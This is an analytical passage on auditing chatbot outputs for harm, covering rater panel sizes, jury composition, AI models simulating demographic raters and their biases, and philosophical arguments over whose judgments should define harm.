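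Small panels are especially risky under a rule that a majority in any one country suffices. Suppose a system operates in ten countries and 40 per cent of people in each would object to an output. With ten raters per country, there is an 84 per cent chance that six or more raters on at least one panel will object, even though most people in every country would not. With 100 raters per country, the chance of a majority objecting on at least one panel falls to about 16 per cent. The cultural sensitivity score in the previous section has a similar weakness when it relies on a few raters per group.

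In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a limited budget for ratings. If *K* people rate each of *N* items, the researcher pays for *N* × *K* ratings, so more raters per item means fewer items. The team simulated this trade-off using statistical models fitted to real datasets, including toxic comments and chatbot conversations.

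One simulation study generated human ratings for each item, then generated answers from two imaginary AI systems. The first system's answers followed the same pattern as the human ratings, while the second's mixed that pattern with random noise. The study then tested how many ratings it took to show reliably that the first system matched people better.

The best division of the budget depended on how they measured the match. Accuracy compares only the most common answers. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes a comment that 51 per cent of people find offensive from one that 95 per cent do. In simulations based on D3code, whose raters came from 21 countries, and with noise making up 30 per cent of the second system's pattern, accuracy required 2,500 ratings, with two raters for each of 1,250 comments. Total variation required only 1,000 ratings, but with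 140 raters per comment.

That budget covers about seven comments. Seven may be enough to distinguish two simulated systems, but an audit has to cover many kinds of output, and seven comments could not represent everything a chatbot says about religion, sex and disability. The researchers also could not afford to collect new ratings to check their results.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents. This doesn't necessarily contradict Korn and Welty, because the study compared only one and two raters and aimed for a stable ranking. An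 auditor who needs to know whether a joke divides the public has more reason to pay for a large panel than someone ranking systems.

The estimates in *Forest vs Tree* were also too optimistic, because the simulation treated ratings of different items as independent. But one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater is likely to be strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by repeatedly sampling from real datasets while keeping track of who had rated what. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed to compare systems by accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot conversations, two of the measures that compare the spread of answers needed 100 raters per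 conversation instead of 40.

If the same 50 people rate all 1,000 outputs in an audit, the auditor has 50,000 ratings from only 50 people. An unusually strict panel would raise the harm rate for every output, and adding outputs would not correct this bias. The auditor could reduce this risk by recruiting several hundred people and giving each a random part of the outputs.

None of these studies provides a number that regulators can use directly, because the studies compare one system with another, while an audit has to compare a harm rate with a limit, perhaps separately for each group. An auditor could save money by starting with a few raters from each group and adding more for outputs they disagree on. The auditor would have to fix the rule for adding raters in advance, because otherwise they might stop when the result suited them.

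### Choosing the panel's seats openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that taking a majority vote among whoever happened to label a dataset is a choice, usually unstated, about whose judgment counts. It presents a system for classifying toxic comments in which the person in charge has to make this choice openly by allocating seats on a jury. For example, a moderator might reserve six of twelve seats for women or three for Black jurors.

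The system starts from a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments, and learns to predict how each person would rate a new comment. It then draws many juries with the chosen composition, predicts every juror's rating and reports the verdict of the median jury. It also shows how often these juries would disagree with one another, so the user can see how much the verdict depends on who was drawn.

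Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with the original dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The new juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. This shows how much a jury's composition matters, but not whether the new verdicts were better, because the study had no independent standard for what is toxic.

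The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were also off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. An auditor could avoid this error by using real people as jurors, at greater cost.

Seats can also vary with the subject. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site that reserves four of twelve seats for the group an article concerns, so that more women judge comments on women's issues. In an AI audit, this would combine two populations that the law often treats separately, the system's users and the people an output is about. It would also require a rule for deciding which group an output concerns, since a joke about a Muslim woman's headscarf could concern Muslims, women or only Muslim women.

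Even if a company discloses which jury it chose, it could try different juries until it found one that cleared its system, and then present that jury as a considered choice. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to register how the jury's seats are allocated before anyone collects ratings.

Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. For the joke about a religious custom, the share of raters on a large panel who object would be 20 per cent plus half of B's share of the seats, so it would reach 50 per cent only if B held 60 per cent of the seats. Regulators who disagreed about whether B should have a fifth or half of the seats would therefore reach the same verdict on this joke, and could limit their argument to outputs where the difference would change the verdict.

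## Can AI models stand in for a population of raters

An audit that showed 1,000 outputs to 50 raters in each of ten countries would need half a million ratings. A model judge, an AI model used in place of human raters, could produce them for a small fraction of the cost. The auditor can describe a person in the prompt, ask how that person would judge an output, and repeat this with many descriptions. The auditor can also train a model on past ratings, as Gordon and colleagues did for their simulated juries.

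Social scientists call the prompting method "silicon sampling". In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and had it answer in their place. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. This was probably an easy case, because party and ideology predict a person's vote much better than they predict whether that person will find a particular joke insulting.

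### Arbel's simulated reasonable people

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes that judges and regulators consult simulated lay people much as they consult a dictionary for the ordinary meaning of a word. Surveys of real people are slow, and Arbel cites an estimate that each one costs the US government $65,000. A regulator worried about a juice labelled "made from natural fruit" could show half of the simulated shoppers the front of the carton and the other half the full ingredient list, then compare what the two groups believed about the juice.

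To test the idea, Arbel repeated three published studies of human judgment with eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The prompts described individuals such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democratic. Arbel collected each answer in a new session so that a model's answer to one version of a case could not affect its answer to another. He counted a replication as successful if a change in the case moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

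Two of the studies changed the facts of a case. Jaeger's study of carelessness varied how common a precaution was and how much it cost. In the other, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the sales clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is.

| Change in the case | Scale | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution, instead of few | Carelessness, 21 points | +5.0 | +9.7 |
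| The precaution is cheap, instead of expensive | Carelessness, 21 points | +1.1 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the product | How much the lie matters, 1 to 7 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the product | How far the customer consented, 1 to 7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |

On average, the models got the direction of every effect right, including the odd result that people think the lie about the points matters more but undermines consent less. But the sizes of the effects were often far off, and the average ratings could also differ a lot. When the clerk lied about the points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.7, above the midpoint of the scale, while the models averaged 2.4. An auditor who used the midpoint as the cutoff would have concluded from people's ratings that the customer consented, and from the models' ratings that the customer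 did not.

The remaining study asked about a $2.99 fee hidden in a contract's small print. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models ranked these three judgments in the same order. Five of the eight gave ratings closer to those of lay people than to those of legally trained respondents, but a split that small could easily be due to chance.

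Arbel concludes that simulated people are better at showing what matters to the public than how much it matters. That would make them more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for checking a harm rate against a legal limit. Arbel also expects models to favour majority views, to become less accurate as the simulated group gets narrower, and to fall behind when social norms change. Arbel recommends consulting a minority directly when a decision is likely to affect it deeply.

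Another reason for caution is that the models may have learned the results of the human studies during training, since those studies came out in 2020 and 2021. Using a new session for each answer stops a model from comparing its answers, but it does not remove anything it learned about the experiment in training. Arbel acknowledges that such leakage is possible. A stronger test would use human data that was unpublished when the models were trained.

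### Answers that vary too little

Patel and colleagues tested models without giving them personalities. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 what amount of 25 things is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and asked each model every question 20 times. About 250 people answered the same questions, and a similar number of other people gave the ideal amount instead.

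The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were usually much closer together. For example, nearly all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. They also tended to favour governments and companies. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People wanted a carmaker to spend 15 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5 per cent. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect this tendency, so it needs a dedicated test.

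Too little variation among simulated raters is a serious fault in an audit. If 30 per cent of people find an output insulting and a model always gives the majority's answer, none of a thousand simulated raters will call it insulting. The error makes no difference under majority rule, but it hides the "significant minority" that the FTC's deception policy protects. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same lack of variation in simulated survey answers generally.

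More information about each person can help models predict that person's answers. The same paper describes a project that gave models two-hour interviews with people and then had the models answer a long-running American survey as those people would. The models predicted each person's answers about 85 per cent as well as the person's own earlier answers did. But an auditor who can interview someone for two hours could instead ask that person to rate some outputs.

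A simulated sample can also have the right totals but unrealistic individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated respondents combined their answers as real ones do, and no model came as close as a second group of humans would. For example, a model might correctly predict that 20 per cent of people object to jokes about religion and 20 per cent to jokes about sex, but not whether the same people object to both. An auditor who relied on such a model to learn whether a chatbot's harms all fall on one group would get the wrong answer.

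### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers resembled those of white, male, older and more educated people slightly more than those of other people. Every group scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on a measure of similarity to the models, where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. The human groups seldom disagreed with each other about these questions, so the study could not show much about which groups' answers the models' answers resemble when the groups do disagree.

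Offensive language is a better test because groups of raters disagree about it more. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that models' ratings were closer to White raters' and that adding a rater's demographic details to the prompt did not reliably help. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also found that models' ratings were closer to White raters' than to Black raters'.

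*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It uses five-point ratings by 971 people of how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were. It then gives the same texts to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and records the probability each model assigns to each of the five answers.

They compared the full spread of a group's ratings with the model's probabilities, because averages can mislead. If half of a group finds a comment harmless and half finds it very offensive, a model that always picks the middle of the scale has the right average and matches nobody. Their measure is based on how much probability someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one spread into the other:

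*similarity = 1 − (probability moved × steps moved) / 4*

In this example, all the probability has to move two steps, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

When the prompt included no demographic details, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. For instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as chatbots are, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the scale. The gap between men and women was very small. A model judge is therefore not neutral when an auditor doesn't specify a population.

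Occhipinti and colleagues then told the models which demographic group to answer as. On average, this barely changed how closely instruction-tuned models matched human raters, but only because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The match improved for White raters and for men, and worsened for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black person reduced its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman reduced its similarity to Black women by 0.087.

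The reason seems to be that the models exaggerate how much groups differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than all raters did on average, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than everyone else's, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. The models apparently treated these groups as easily offended. A company that used such a judge would overstate how many women its chatbot offends. The judge would also be wrong about which outputs offend them and how much, so the company might remove harmless answers, even though its overestimate might look like caution.

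Demographic prompts did improve the match with every group for base models, which have learned only to continue text, although their match was worse to begin with. This suggests that instruction tuning is a source of the problem.

All 23 models were small by current standards, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and all the texts were in English. The larger models matched human raters better overall, but they did not respond better to demographic prompts. The leading models of late 2026 may respond better, but someone would have to test them before an auditor could rely on that.

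Similar gaps appear outside the US. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulating public opinion in Singapore worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44.

### Countries, cultural quadrants and communities

Naming the respondent's country in the prompt can make a model much better at reproducing differences between countries. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a large European survey in which this raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained on a typical question.

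Saakyan and colleagues had four small models predict whether most people in each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would call each of about 7,100 comments and chatbot conversations unsafe. They trained two of the models, DeBERTa-Large (an older text classifier) and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the human ratings. They prompted the other two, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

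The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms. A program that labels everything unsafe scores 0.67 when half of the items are unsafe. The models beat this program on two datasets but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three with raters from all four quadrants. They did worst on the two quadrants with the fewest raters in existing datasets, secular countries with survival values and traditional countries with self-expression values.

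The same researchers had somewhat more success using models to choose which items people should rate. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to separate items that every quadrant considered safe from items that only one quadrant considered unsafe. Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. The gain is modest, because half the items were of each kind and flagging everything would have scored about 0.67. Saakyan and colleagues still recommend the method for auditors who can't afford a diverse panel for every item. An auditor who uses it should also send raters a random sample of the items the model did not flag, to find out what it misses.

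Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. They recruited 19 people from five African communities to score 199 illustrated AI-generated stories about living with diabetes, from 0 to 100, on how well each story fitted the rater's own culture. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the same stories with the same criteria.

| Community | Agreement among human raters (1 is perfect) | Correlation between model judges and human raters |
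|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

The models predicted Luo scores well and AmaXhosa scores badly, even though the AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as much as the Luo raters did. Disagreement among the human raters therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. An auditor who had validated a model judge on Luo speakers could not have safely used it for the Kikuyu, even though they live in the same country.

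The models also got the average scores wrong. Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of only 24.5, and the model judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. One complaint from these raters was that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low.

The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only about 40 stories and a handful of raters per community, and a story that fits a culture badly is not necessarily harmful. But an AI judge that does not detect what feels foreign or disrespectful to a community will probably also miss some of what insults it.

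### What a regulator would have to check

Suppose a company reports that 10,000 simulated Brazilians found 2 per cent of its chatbot's outputs insulting. No actual Brazilians rated the outputs, so the figure is a prediction of what a survey would show. Before accepting it, a regulator would need ratings of the chatbot's outputs from real Brazilians who were asked the same question.

These ratings should be new, because models may have seen published datasets during training. Occhipinti and colleagues note that this would make their own models look better than they are. Old ratings may also reflect attitudes that have since changed. The company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it replaced the judge with a new version.

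How to compare a model's ratings with people's ratings depends on how the company uses them. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) distinguishes between predicting individual answers, reproducing the spread of answers in a population, and reproducing the relationships between answers. A harm rate depends mainly on the spread, because the auditor needs to know what share of people object to each output.

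Overall agreement is a poor measure when harm is rare. Suppose a panel of Black Brazilians marks 60 of 1,000 outputs as insulting, and the model judge also marks 60, but only 30 are the same. The harm rates are identical and the verdicts agree on 94 per cent of outputs, yet the judge has missed half of what the panel found insulting. A judge that marked nothing would also agree with the panel on 94 per cent of outputs. The regulator should therefore measure how much of what the panel found insulting the judge also marked, and how many of the outputs the judge marked were not insulting to the panel.

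The company would have to report these figures separately for each group whose judgment matters to the audit, with enough human raters in each group. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, demographic prompts had an average effect close to zero but worsened the match with Black raters.

If an AI judge scores everything about 40 points too high for one community, an auditor who has human ratings can subtract the difference. This kind of adjustment won't help if the judge ranks outputs in the wrong order, so people have to do the rating in that case.

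The regulator would also need the exact prompt, including any examples in it. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. Adding randomly chosen examples to the prompt reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, from 70 to 52 per cent. GPT-5.1 did slightly better with the examples. The test covered only 50 items, but it shows how a company could change a model's verdict by changing only the prompt. The company should register the prompt before the ratings begin, as with the seats on a jury.

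Checking a model judge properly reduces how much it saves. If an audit covers only 1,000 outputs, the check may take nearly as many human ratings as an audit without the model. A model judge is easier to justify when a company has to screen millions of outputs or repeat the same test every week, and can have people rate a fresh random sample each time.

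## Who should count: the arguments

A regulator needs a moral or political argument to decide which population's judgments should count. Careful sampling can make a panel represent a population more accurately, and a validated model judge can imitate that population for less money, but neither helps with the choice of population. Serious arguments support five answers: the public of the regulator's country, the system's users, the group an output affects, the most vulnerable people it may reach, and no population at all.

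Four chatbot outputs make useful test cases. The table gives invented percentages of people in each population who would call the output harmful.

| Output | Public | Users | People the output is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coded slur that hardly anyone outside the small minority it targets recognises | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| A factual answer about a gay couple's wedding | 70% | 60% | 5% |
| A polite account of historians' doubts about a small religion's origins | 4% | 4% | 85% |
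| A humiliating story about a real student, written to amuse the user's friends | 80% | 10% | 95% |

Most people who believe in equal citizenship and free debate would probably flag the slur and the story and clear the other two. None of the three populations reaches all four verdicts by majority vote. The slur and the account of the religion are the hardest to separate, because they divide people in exactly the same way. An aggregation rule that uses only these percentages has to treat them alike, so any reason for flagging one and clearing the other must be based on something other than the percentages.

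### The public of the jurisdiction

The democratic argument has three premises:

1. A verdict that an output is harmful works like a rule. The company has to stop producing it, and everyone in the country loses access to it.
2. People who have to live under a rule should have an equal say in making it.
3. If parliament bans "harmful" outputs without defining the word, a representative sample of residents is the nearest substitute for that say.

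In political philosophy, the all-subjected principle holds that people should have a say in the decisions that bind them. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, justifies it by appeal to personal autonomy, arguing that laws that shape people's lives expose them to domination and that a vote gives them some protection. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should set the limits of the demos, the people entitled to decide.

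The step from voters to raters is weaker, because voters can organise, argue with each other and remove a government, while a thousand paid raters answer alone and nobody can vote them out. A defender could reply that the raters do not govern, since parliament passed the law, the regulator answers to parliament, and the raters only tell the regulator what the public considers harmful. But this reply works only if the regulator is free to reject their judgment.

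The wedding example shows why a regulator might need to do this. Seventy per cent of the public would flag a factual answer because it mentions homosexuality. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended laws based on such feelings. According to The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, he wanted the law to tolerate as much individual liberty as possible, up to the point where ordinary people felt enough "intolerance, indignation and disgust". Homosexuality was one of his examples. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that these feelings can come from prejudice or ignorance as easily as from good reasons. A survey that counts them does not show where they come from.

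Supporters of democracy do not have to accept Devlin's conclusion. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that some limits on majorities follow from democracy itself. Any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to count votes for genocide. The same reasoning applies here, on a much smaller scale. A regulator polls all residents because each of them counts equally. A verdict that the mere mention of some residents' marriages is harmful contradicts that equality, so the regulator could set it aside on democratic grounds. This also partly answers the Supreme Court of Canada's worry in *Labaye* about majorities that punish harmless minorities.

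An appeal to equality is weaker in the example of the slur, because the public there is unfamiliar with the word, not hostile to the minority.

### The system's users

One argument is that users' judgment should be the standard, because users know best how an output affects them and adults may accept risks to themselves. Users read the outputs, know what they asked for, and are the first to suffer if a chatbot deceives or insults them. They may also have chosen the risk. If a novelist asks for brutal criticism of a manuscript, it seems presumptuous for strangers to call the reply abusive.

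The story about the student entertains the user's friends but harms the student, so the people who see an output are not always the ones who suffer from it. The friends' enjoyment is no evidence that the student is unharmed, and they cannot consent on the student's behalf. A defender of user panels could sensibly limit them to outputs that affect only the user, such as flattery or misleading advice, but that would exclude much of what auditors look for, including the slur.

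A survey of current users omits everyone the system has already driven away. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, 200 find it insulting, and 150 of those leave. A survey of the remaining 850 will show that about 6 per cent found it insulting, although 20 per cent of all the people who tried it did.

People who have not yet started using a system are missing too. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76 per cent of the prompts were in English, though English accounts for only about 26 per cent of internet users. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the site's rankings reflect the preferences of English-speaking early adopters. Many people write to chatbots in a second language, so the figures probably exaggerate how unusual the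 voters are. Still, a company that drew its raters from such a site could hardly claim that they represent the users it hopes to reach next year.

### Those whom a decision affects

The argument for asking affected groups goes back to a maxim from Roman law that what touches everyone should have everyone's approval. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its modern appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they can't control. By this argument, members of a minority harmed by a slur should help decide whether a chatbot may use it.

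It is hard to say who is affected. A decision on whether to ban all jokes about the minority, for example, also affects comedians and their audiences. Goodin concludes that the principle is coherent only if it includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which means almost everybody in the world.

Goodin thinks including too many people does little damage, because those with no interest at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. He accepts that the argument fails if their votes are not random, and raters' answers usually won't be. Suppose the minority makes up 1 per cent of the public. If everyone else guessed at random, 50.35 per cent of the public would flag the slur, a majority far too narrow for an ordinary survey to detect. But people who don't know the word will call it harmless instead of guessing, so only 4 per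 cent of the public will flag it.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* presents Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but argues that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose. The paper also points out that a principle based on interests gives no obvious reason for equal votes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a version that gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake.

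Weighting the ratings could get the slur flagged, but the weights would have to be enormous. If 85 per cent of the minority and 3 per cent of everyone else object, each member's rating would have to count about 133 times as much as an outsider's to produce a majority objecting. The same weight would also flag the account of the small religion, whose members could say they have just as much at stake.

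Other critics accept that affected people matter but deny that this entitles them to a vote. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's example of a woman's rejected suitors, who may be deeply affected by her choice but get no say in whom she marries. Job candidates likewise don't sit on the committee that chooses between them. Miller thinks affected people can generally demand due consideration of their interests, sometimes a chance to speak, and only in a narrower range of cases a place among those who decide.

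*Who Should Decide?* finds that being affected by a decision often bears more on how it should be made than on who should make it. A regulator could therefore be obliged to hear from members of the small religion and still clear the account of its history. Similarly, under Recital 90 of the Digital Services Act, platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most impacted, but those groups have no veto.

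### What outsiders miss

Affected groups also have a claim to be counted because of what they know. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 elementary school teachers on Oʻahu, Hawaii, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The teachers discussed AI-generated classroom materials and sketched tools for auditing them.

Most participants found a maths problem or exercise about pineapples shallow or offensive because the fruit is associated with the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop saw no bias. Participants in that workshop said they had never heard of a traditional bamboo stamp when the researchers showed them pictures that misrepresented it. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop predicted that many new arrivals from the mainland would use such material "without thinking twice".

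Zhao and colleagues conclude that these differences in knowledge "ought to shape whose judgments carry weight". They propose that newcomers start with simpler auditing tasks and take on more as they gain the community's trust, and that auditors record their reasons when they disagree. The sample was small, and teachers chose whether to take part, so the study cannot show how common these views are. But even a few teachers are enough to show that an outsider can miss an error because they have never seen the real object.

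Zahra and colleagues go further and want affected communities to help define what an evaluation measures, as well as supply ratings. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, is an example of what can happen without their involvement. Of its 4,326 questions, 117 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the researchers traced them all to one contributor. These questions make the test look more international than it is, and one person's interest determines what it measures about Colombia.

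Their own audit also shows how hard it is to judge cultural exclusion. Two raters applied the researchers' criteria to 52 questions. Even after discussing their differences, they agreed less than would be expected by chance on whether a question neglected the Global South (−0.40, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion needs more work. Involving a community might improve it, but community members would also need a definition they could apply consistently.

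In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how researchers collect human ratings. They argue that majority labels erase informed dissent and that some of the consensus is insincere. Paid raters report that companies can reject their work and withhold payment if they depart from the expected answer, which gives them a reason to guess what the company wants.

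The review describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago. Student raters "consistently underestimated aggression", while community members flagged more posts, which Munir and colleagues attribute to a wish to protect their communities. The word "underestimated" implies that the community members' labels were correct. That seems right if they recognised threats in local expressions that the students did not understand. But if they flagged doubtful posts because they would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one threat, they were also deciding how much risk to accept, and students could disagree with that decision without having misread the posts.

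### Identity as a stand-in for a view

Auditors looking for people who can give informed judgments usually start with race, gender or religion. Fleisig and colleagues warn that these traits explain only part of the disagreement between raters. In one study they cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation each did little on its own to predict how people rated hate speech. In another, race mattered but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem were also very informative. Saakyan and colleagues similarly found that most differences in strictness are between individuals with the same background.

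*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 2,179 people in the US to rate biased image search results. Some searches for weddings or romantic couples showed only heterosexual couples. Among people with minority sexual orientations, 47 per cent rated these results at least somewhat harmful, compared with 28 per cent of others. Despite this substantial difference, a panel of only the affected group would still have narrowly cleared the results by majority vote.

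Race did not follow the same pattern. When searches for "CEO" or "babies" showed only white people, 63 per cent of people from racial minorities and 66 per cent of others rated the results at least somewhat harmful. The researchers found no significant difference after taking other factors into account. People who had experienced more everyday discrimination gave higher harm ratings, as did people with friends or relatives in gender or sexual minorities.

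Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting such people as allies, partly to spare minorities the work of reading offensive material. This would reduce a real burden, but the researchers chose their examples from published work that had already called them biased, so a high rating shows agreement with earlier researchers. An auditor who selected raters for their high ratings would risk deciding the audit's result in advance.

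These findings weaken the case for treating one member of a group as its spokesperson more than they weaken the case for including the group. Fleisig and colleagues still want researchers to hear from people of many backgrounds, even when those people often agree, because they may disagree only on particular subjects. They also object to simply averaging people's judgments, because some people are better informed than others and some face more serious consequences.

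The Hawaiian study suggests that familiarity is a better criterion than ancestry. Zhao and colleagues contrast recent arrivals with both Native Hawaiians and *kamaʻāina*, or long-term residents, so the groups differed partly in how well they knew the place. For the coded slur, an auditor could similarly ask whether raters recognise the word and have had it used against them. The auditor could use identity to help find such people, but identity alone would not qualify them.

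### The most vulnerable

Some argue that regulators should judge harm from the perspective of the most vulnerable person an output may reach. Legislators often write protective rules for people who cannot easily protect themselves, and a standard based on the average person gives most weight to those who need the rule least. On this view, an output that is safe for the most vulnerable person will also be safe for everyone else.

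The last step fails when people are vulnerable in different ways. Detailed nutritional figures can worsen one user's eating disorder and help another manage diabetes. In the wedding example, parents may describe young children as the most vulnerable audience, but a gay teenager in the same town may be more at risk. The chatbot's silence could harm that teenager.

Even where everyone agrees on who is most vulnerable, protecting them can heavily burden other people. The *Hicklin* test had this problem because it judged books by their effect on the most easily corrupted reader. A defender of such protection can answer that AI systems, unlike printed books, can respond differently to different people. A company could apply a stricter standard only to children's accounts, provided that it can tell children from adults without collecting too much information about everyone.

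Vulnerable people may also be poor judges of the harm they face. A child may enjoy a manipulative companion chatbot, and a person with dementia may not notice that it is deceiving them. Goodin discusses a similar problem in democracy, where guardians represent the interests of people who cannot speak for themselves. A good guardian needs to know what is good for the person and be willing to act on it. Parents usually meet both conditions, but the parents of the gay teenager may meet neither. A regulator would therefore have to choose guardians for the particular harm, such as clinicians for eating disorders, instead of assuming that the nearest adult is suitable.

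This changes what the argument supports. The regulator would count what happens to vulnerable people, but would often rely on others to recognise it.

### Experts and rights

Some people would rather not consult a population at all. Ratings reflect knowledge, but also ignorance, as in the slur example, and prejudice, as in the wedding example. Specialists know more than the public about many harms, and a rule based on rights does not change with local opinion. A regulator could therefore write rules stating what is forbidden and have trained staff apply them.

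The philosopher David Estlund rejects the idea that knowledge alone confers power. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he compares it to reasoning, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He argues that even being right about everything would not give Catholics or economists authority over everyone else. He thinks expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken on other matters, could accept the claim to expertise.

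Suitable experts may not exist, either. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which expertise is not robust enough. A toxicologist can say what dose of a drug is dangerous, but nobody has comparable expertise in how much humiliation is acceptable for the sake of a good joke.

Safety tests that don't specify a population often rely on the judgments of a very small group. In the review by Yu and colleagues, most tests that grade severity relied on their authors' own judgment, used AI-generated labels, or gave no reason for their severity levels.

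A better version of this answer separates the experts' knowledge from their authority. Parliament could enact a rule that protects rights and appoint specialists to apply it, much as it lets doctors certify deaths. Such a rule does well on three of the four outputs, since it can protect discussion of gay weddings and of religious history and prohibit humiliating stories about private people. It could also prohibit ethnic slurs, but specialists who don't know the word would miss it, as the public does. To apply a term like "humiliating", they would still need evidence of how people in the student's position would take the story.

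### Detecting a harm and deciding that it counts

Several of these arguments do not separate the question of who can best detect a harm from the question of who has the authority to decide that it counts. Members of the minority are clearly best able to detect the slur. If that alone gave them authority over what chatbots may say, members of the small religion could claim the same authority over accounts of their history, since they know best what hurts them. Estlund's objection that expertise alone does not confer authority applies to knowledge gained from experience as much as to knowledge gained from study.

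Separating the questions also offers a way to tell the two outputs apart. Suppose outsiders rate both again after reading an explanation, and the share who object to the slur rises from 3 to 65 per cent, while the share who object to the account of the religion rises only from 3 to 4 per cent. Most outsiders agree with the minority about the slur once they know what the word means. They had already understood the account of the religion, and they disagree with its members about whether people should be free to discuss it.

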